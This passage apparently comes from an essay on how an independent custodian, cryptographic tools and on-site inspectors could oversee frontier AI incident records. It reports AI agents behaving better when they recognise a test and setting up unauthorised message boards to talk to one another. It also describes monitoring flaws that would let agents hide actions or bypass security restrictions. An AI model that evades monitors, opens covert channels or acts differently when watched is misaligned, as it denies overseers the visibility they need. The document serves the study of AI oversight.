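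Evaluators rarely get this much today. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) says that evaluators often receive limited access, limited information and little time. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but does not define the term.

Many evaluators have black-box access, meaning they can send a model questions and read its answers but cannot see inside it. Bucknall and colleagues explain that access to the model's internals allows more powerful tests, for example by helping evaluators search automatically for prompts that defeat its safeguards. Information about training also changes how evaluators interpret an answer. GPT-4's ability to draw a unicorn in TikZ, a language for drawing diagrams, is less impressive given that its training data may have contained many similar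 drawings.

Because some models can recognise a test and behave better during it, Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators need to see a model's internals. A double-blind test in an enclave could miss this behaviour too if it recorded only the model's answers.

Outside testing is also limited by its timing, because outsiders have usually tested the finished model just before its release. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), such testing could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A custodian that checks which model passed the March test would have missed it for the same reason.

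These are strong arguments for letting somebody inspect the data, but they don't show that the custodian should hold all of it. Access also does not guarantee useful findings, as Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) argues. METR had over a thousand unredacted transcripts and still described its conclusions cautiously.

### Opening the records in stages

The custodian could start with an aggregate and look more closely only when the aggregate gives it reason to. METR has proposed something similar for companies' own work. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants developers to track all such incidents and investigate the worst in depth. Independent researchers would lead or review the work, and would be able to run the models involved and analyse training data.

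In the example, the developers could agree in advance that any of these results would trigger a closer look:

- the quarterly total reaches 100
- any agent breaks into an outside computer system
- more than a tenth of the reports end up in the "Unclear" row

The total does not show which developer's records to open. The secret-sharing servers could compare each developer's count with a threshold, say 30, and reveal only the names of those above it. D would lose some privacy, but only under a rule it had accepted before it knew its own count.

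Triggers can only respond to what the custodian measures. If agents had quietly exchanged messages without breaking into anything, none of the three would have gone off. D could also keep its count at 30 by recording several events as one. The custodian should therefore open one randomly chosen developer's records each quarter regardless of the results. With five developers, D would have a 59% chance of being inspected at least once in a year and an 83% chance over two years.

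The developers might worry that the custodian would open records without a trigger. To prevent this, D could encrypt each transcript with its own key and use Shamir's scheme to split every key into five shares, three of which are needed to recover it. The holders might be a government testing institute, a university, the developers' trade association, a retired judge and someone D chooses. If a trigger occurs, three of them release their shares for the transcripts in question, and the other transcripts stay sealed.

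This again assumes that the key holders do not collude, because three of them could open a transcript secretly. A contract could require them to combine their shares only inside an enclave that records each opening in a public log, but a determined group could ignore the contract. D could also encrypt a blank page and claim that it was a transcript. Nobody would notice until the key holders opened it, so the random inspections would need to include some sealed records.

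### Inspectors on the premises

Inspectors can also work at the developer's offices, where the records stay. During the summer review of OpenAI's monitoring system, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher. OpenAI staff accompanied them, and they used OpenAI devices that never left the building. They had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. They found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring, and a possible way for OpenAI's coding agents to bypass security restrictions. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this. The flaws could have made a committed log incomplete without anyone at OpenAI intending it.

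GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends making such inspections continuous, with detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear way to escalate urgent problems. It also argues that working inside the company allows stronger security controls. For especially sensitive material, Apollo Research suggests that evaluators could read a model's weights in a secure room, or use privacy-preserving technology to run programs on its internals without being able to copy them. An inspector could therefore use an enclave for the weights and read transcripts in person.

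Agreed questions cannot help assessors find failures that a developer did not anticipate. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire for longer assessments. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI said the access would help assessors find failures it "may not have anticipated".

Critics say the access is too narrow for this purpose. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who says that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on Apollo's approved list contacts its assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask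 to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Conversations with employees can reveal problems that a count of incidents would miss. Several OpenAI researchers told METR that the company's models had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May 2026. An inspector who had talked to them in June might have heard about this before the attack on Hugging Face. A count of incidents would have included the message boards only if someone had already decided to classify them as incidents.

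Inspectors bring back the risks of leaks and favouritism that the custodian's tools were meant to reduce. But letting a few inspectors see a few records is easier to defend than having a central body collect everything.

### Court orders and warnings

A custodian that holds no raw data, and whose servers have deleted their shares, can give a court only totals. OpenAI plans something similar for customers with strict privacy requirements. It says its systems will analyse their conversations without giving its staff access, then discard the data and keep only narrowly defined signals of abuse.

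A government could order the custodian to change its code so that, for example, the program sends each developer's count to an official before calculating the total. This would change the enclave's measurement, so a developer that checked the attestation would notice before sending its data. Requiring the developers' signatures on code changes would also stop the custodian from making the change alone. An order to the chip maker would be harder to detect, because the developers rely on the chip maker's keys to check the attestation. Secret orders to three of the five key holders would also be harder to detect, which is a reason to choose holders in different countries.

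The government could also go straight to the developer. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro. The state can presumably seek OpenAI's records in that case, regardless of what a custodian holds. Privacy-preserving tools would not protect D from an investigation of D, but they would stop an investigator from obtaining the other four developers' records at the same time.

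A custodian that deletes its data may be unable to answer questions it thinks of later. On July 6, while dealing with an earlier security problem, OpenAI replaced its shared package store with a fresh copy, which erased the messages that agents had left there. METR could see only one transcript from before that date, so it could learn little about how the earlier message board had worked. A custodian that deleted its data every quarter to protect privacy would lose evidence in the same way. The developers could keep sealed copies of their own records for several years, which would preserve the evidence without giving the custodian a store for thieves or courts to target.

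A custodian that cannot see the records also cannot warn anyone about what they contain. METR notes that agents from other companies have set up improvised message boards too. A person reading reports from all five developers might have noticed the similarity and alerted the rest of the industry. A custodian that received only the range "between 50 and 99" could not have done so.

The sealed model could provide some warnings. The developers could agree to have it check every report for signs that an attack is still under way or that anyone is in physical danger. If it found either, the enclave would send the developer's name and a short alert to a designated authority. The alert would have to go out immediately, so developers would need to submit reports as incidents happened, not once a quarter. The model would also flag only the dangers on the agreed list, and before July 2026 few people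 would have thought to include agents leaving messages for one another.
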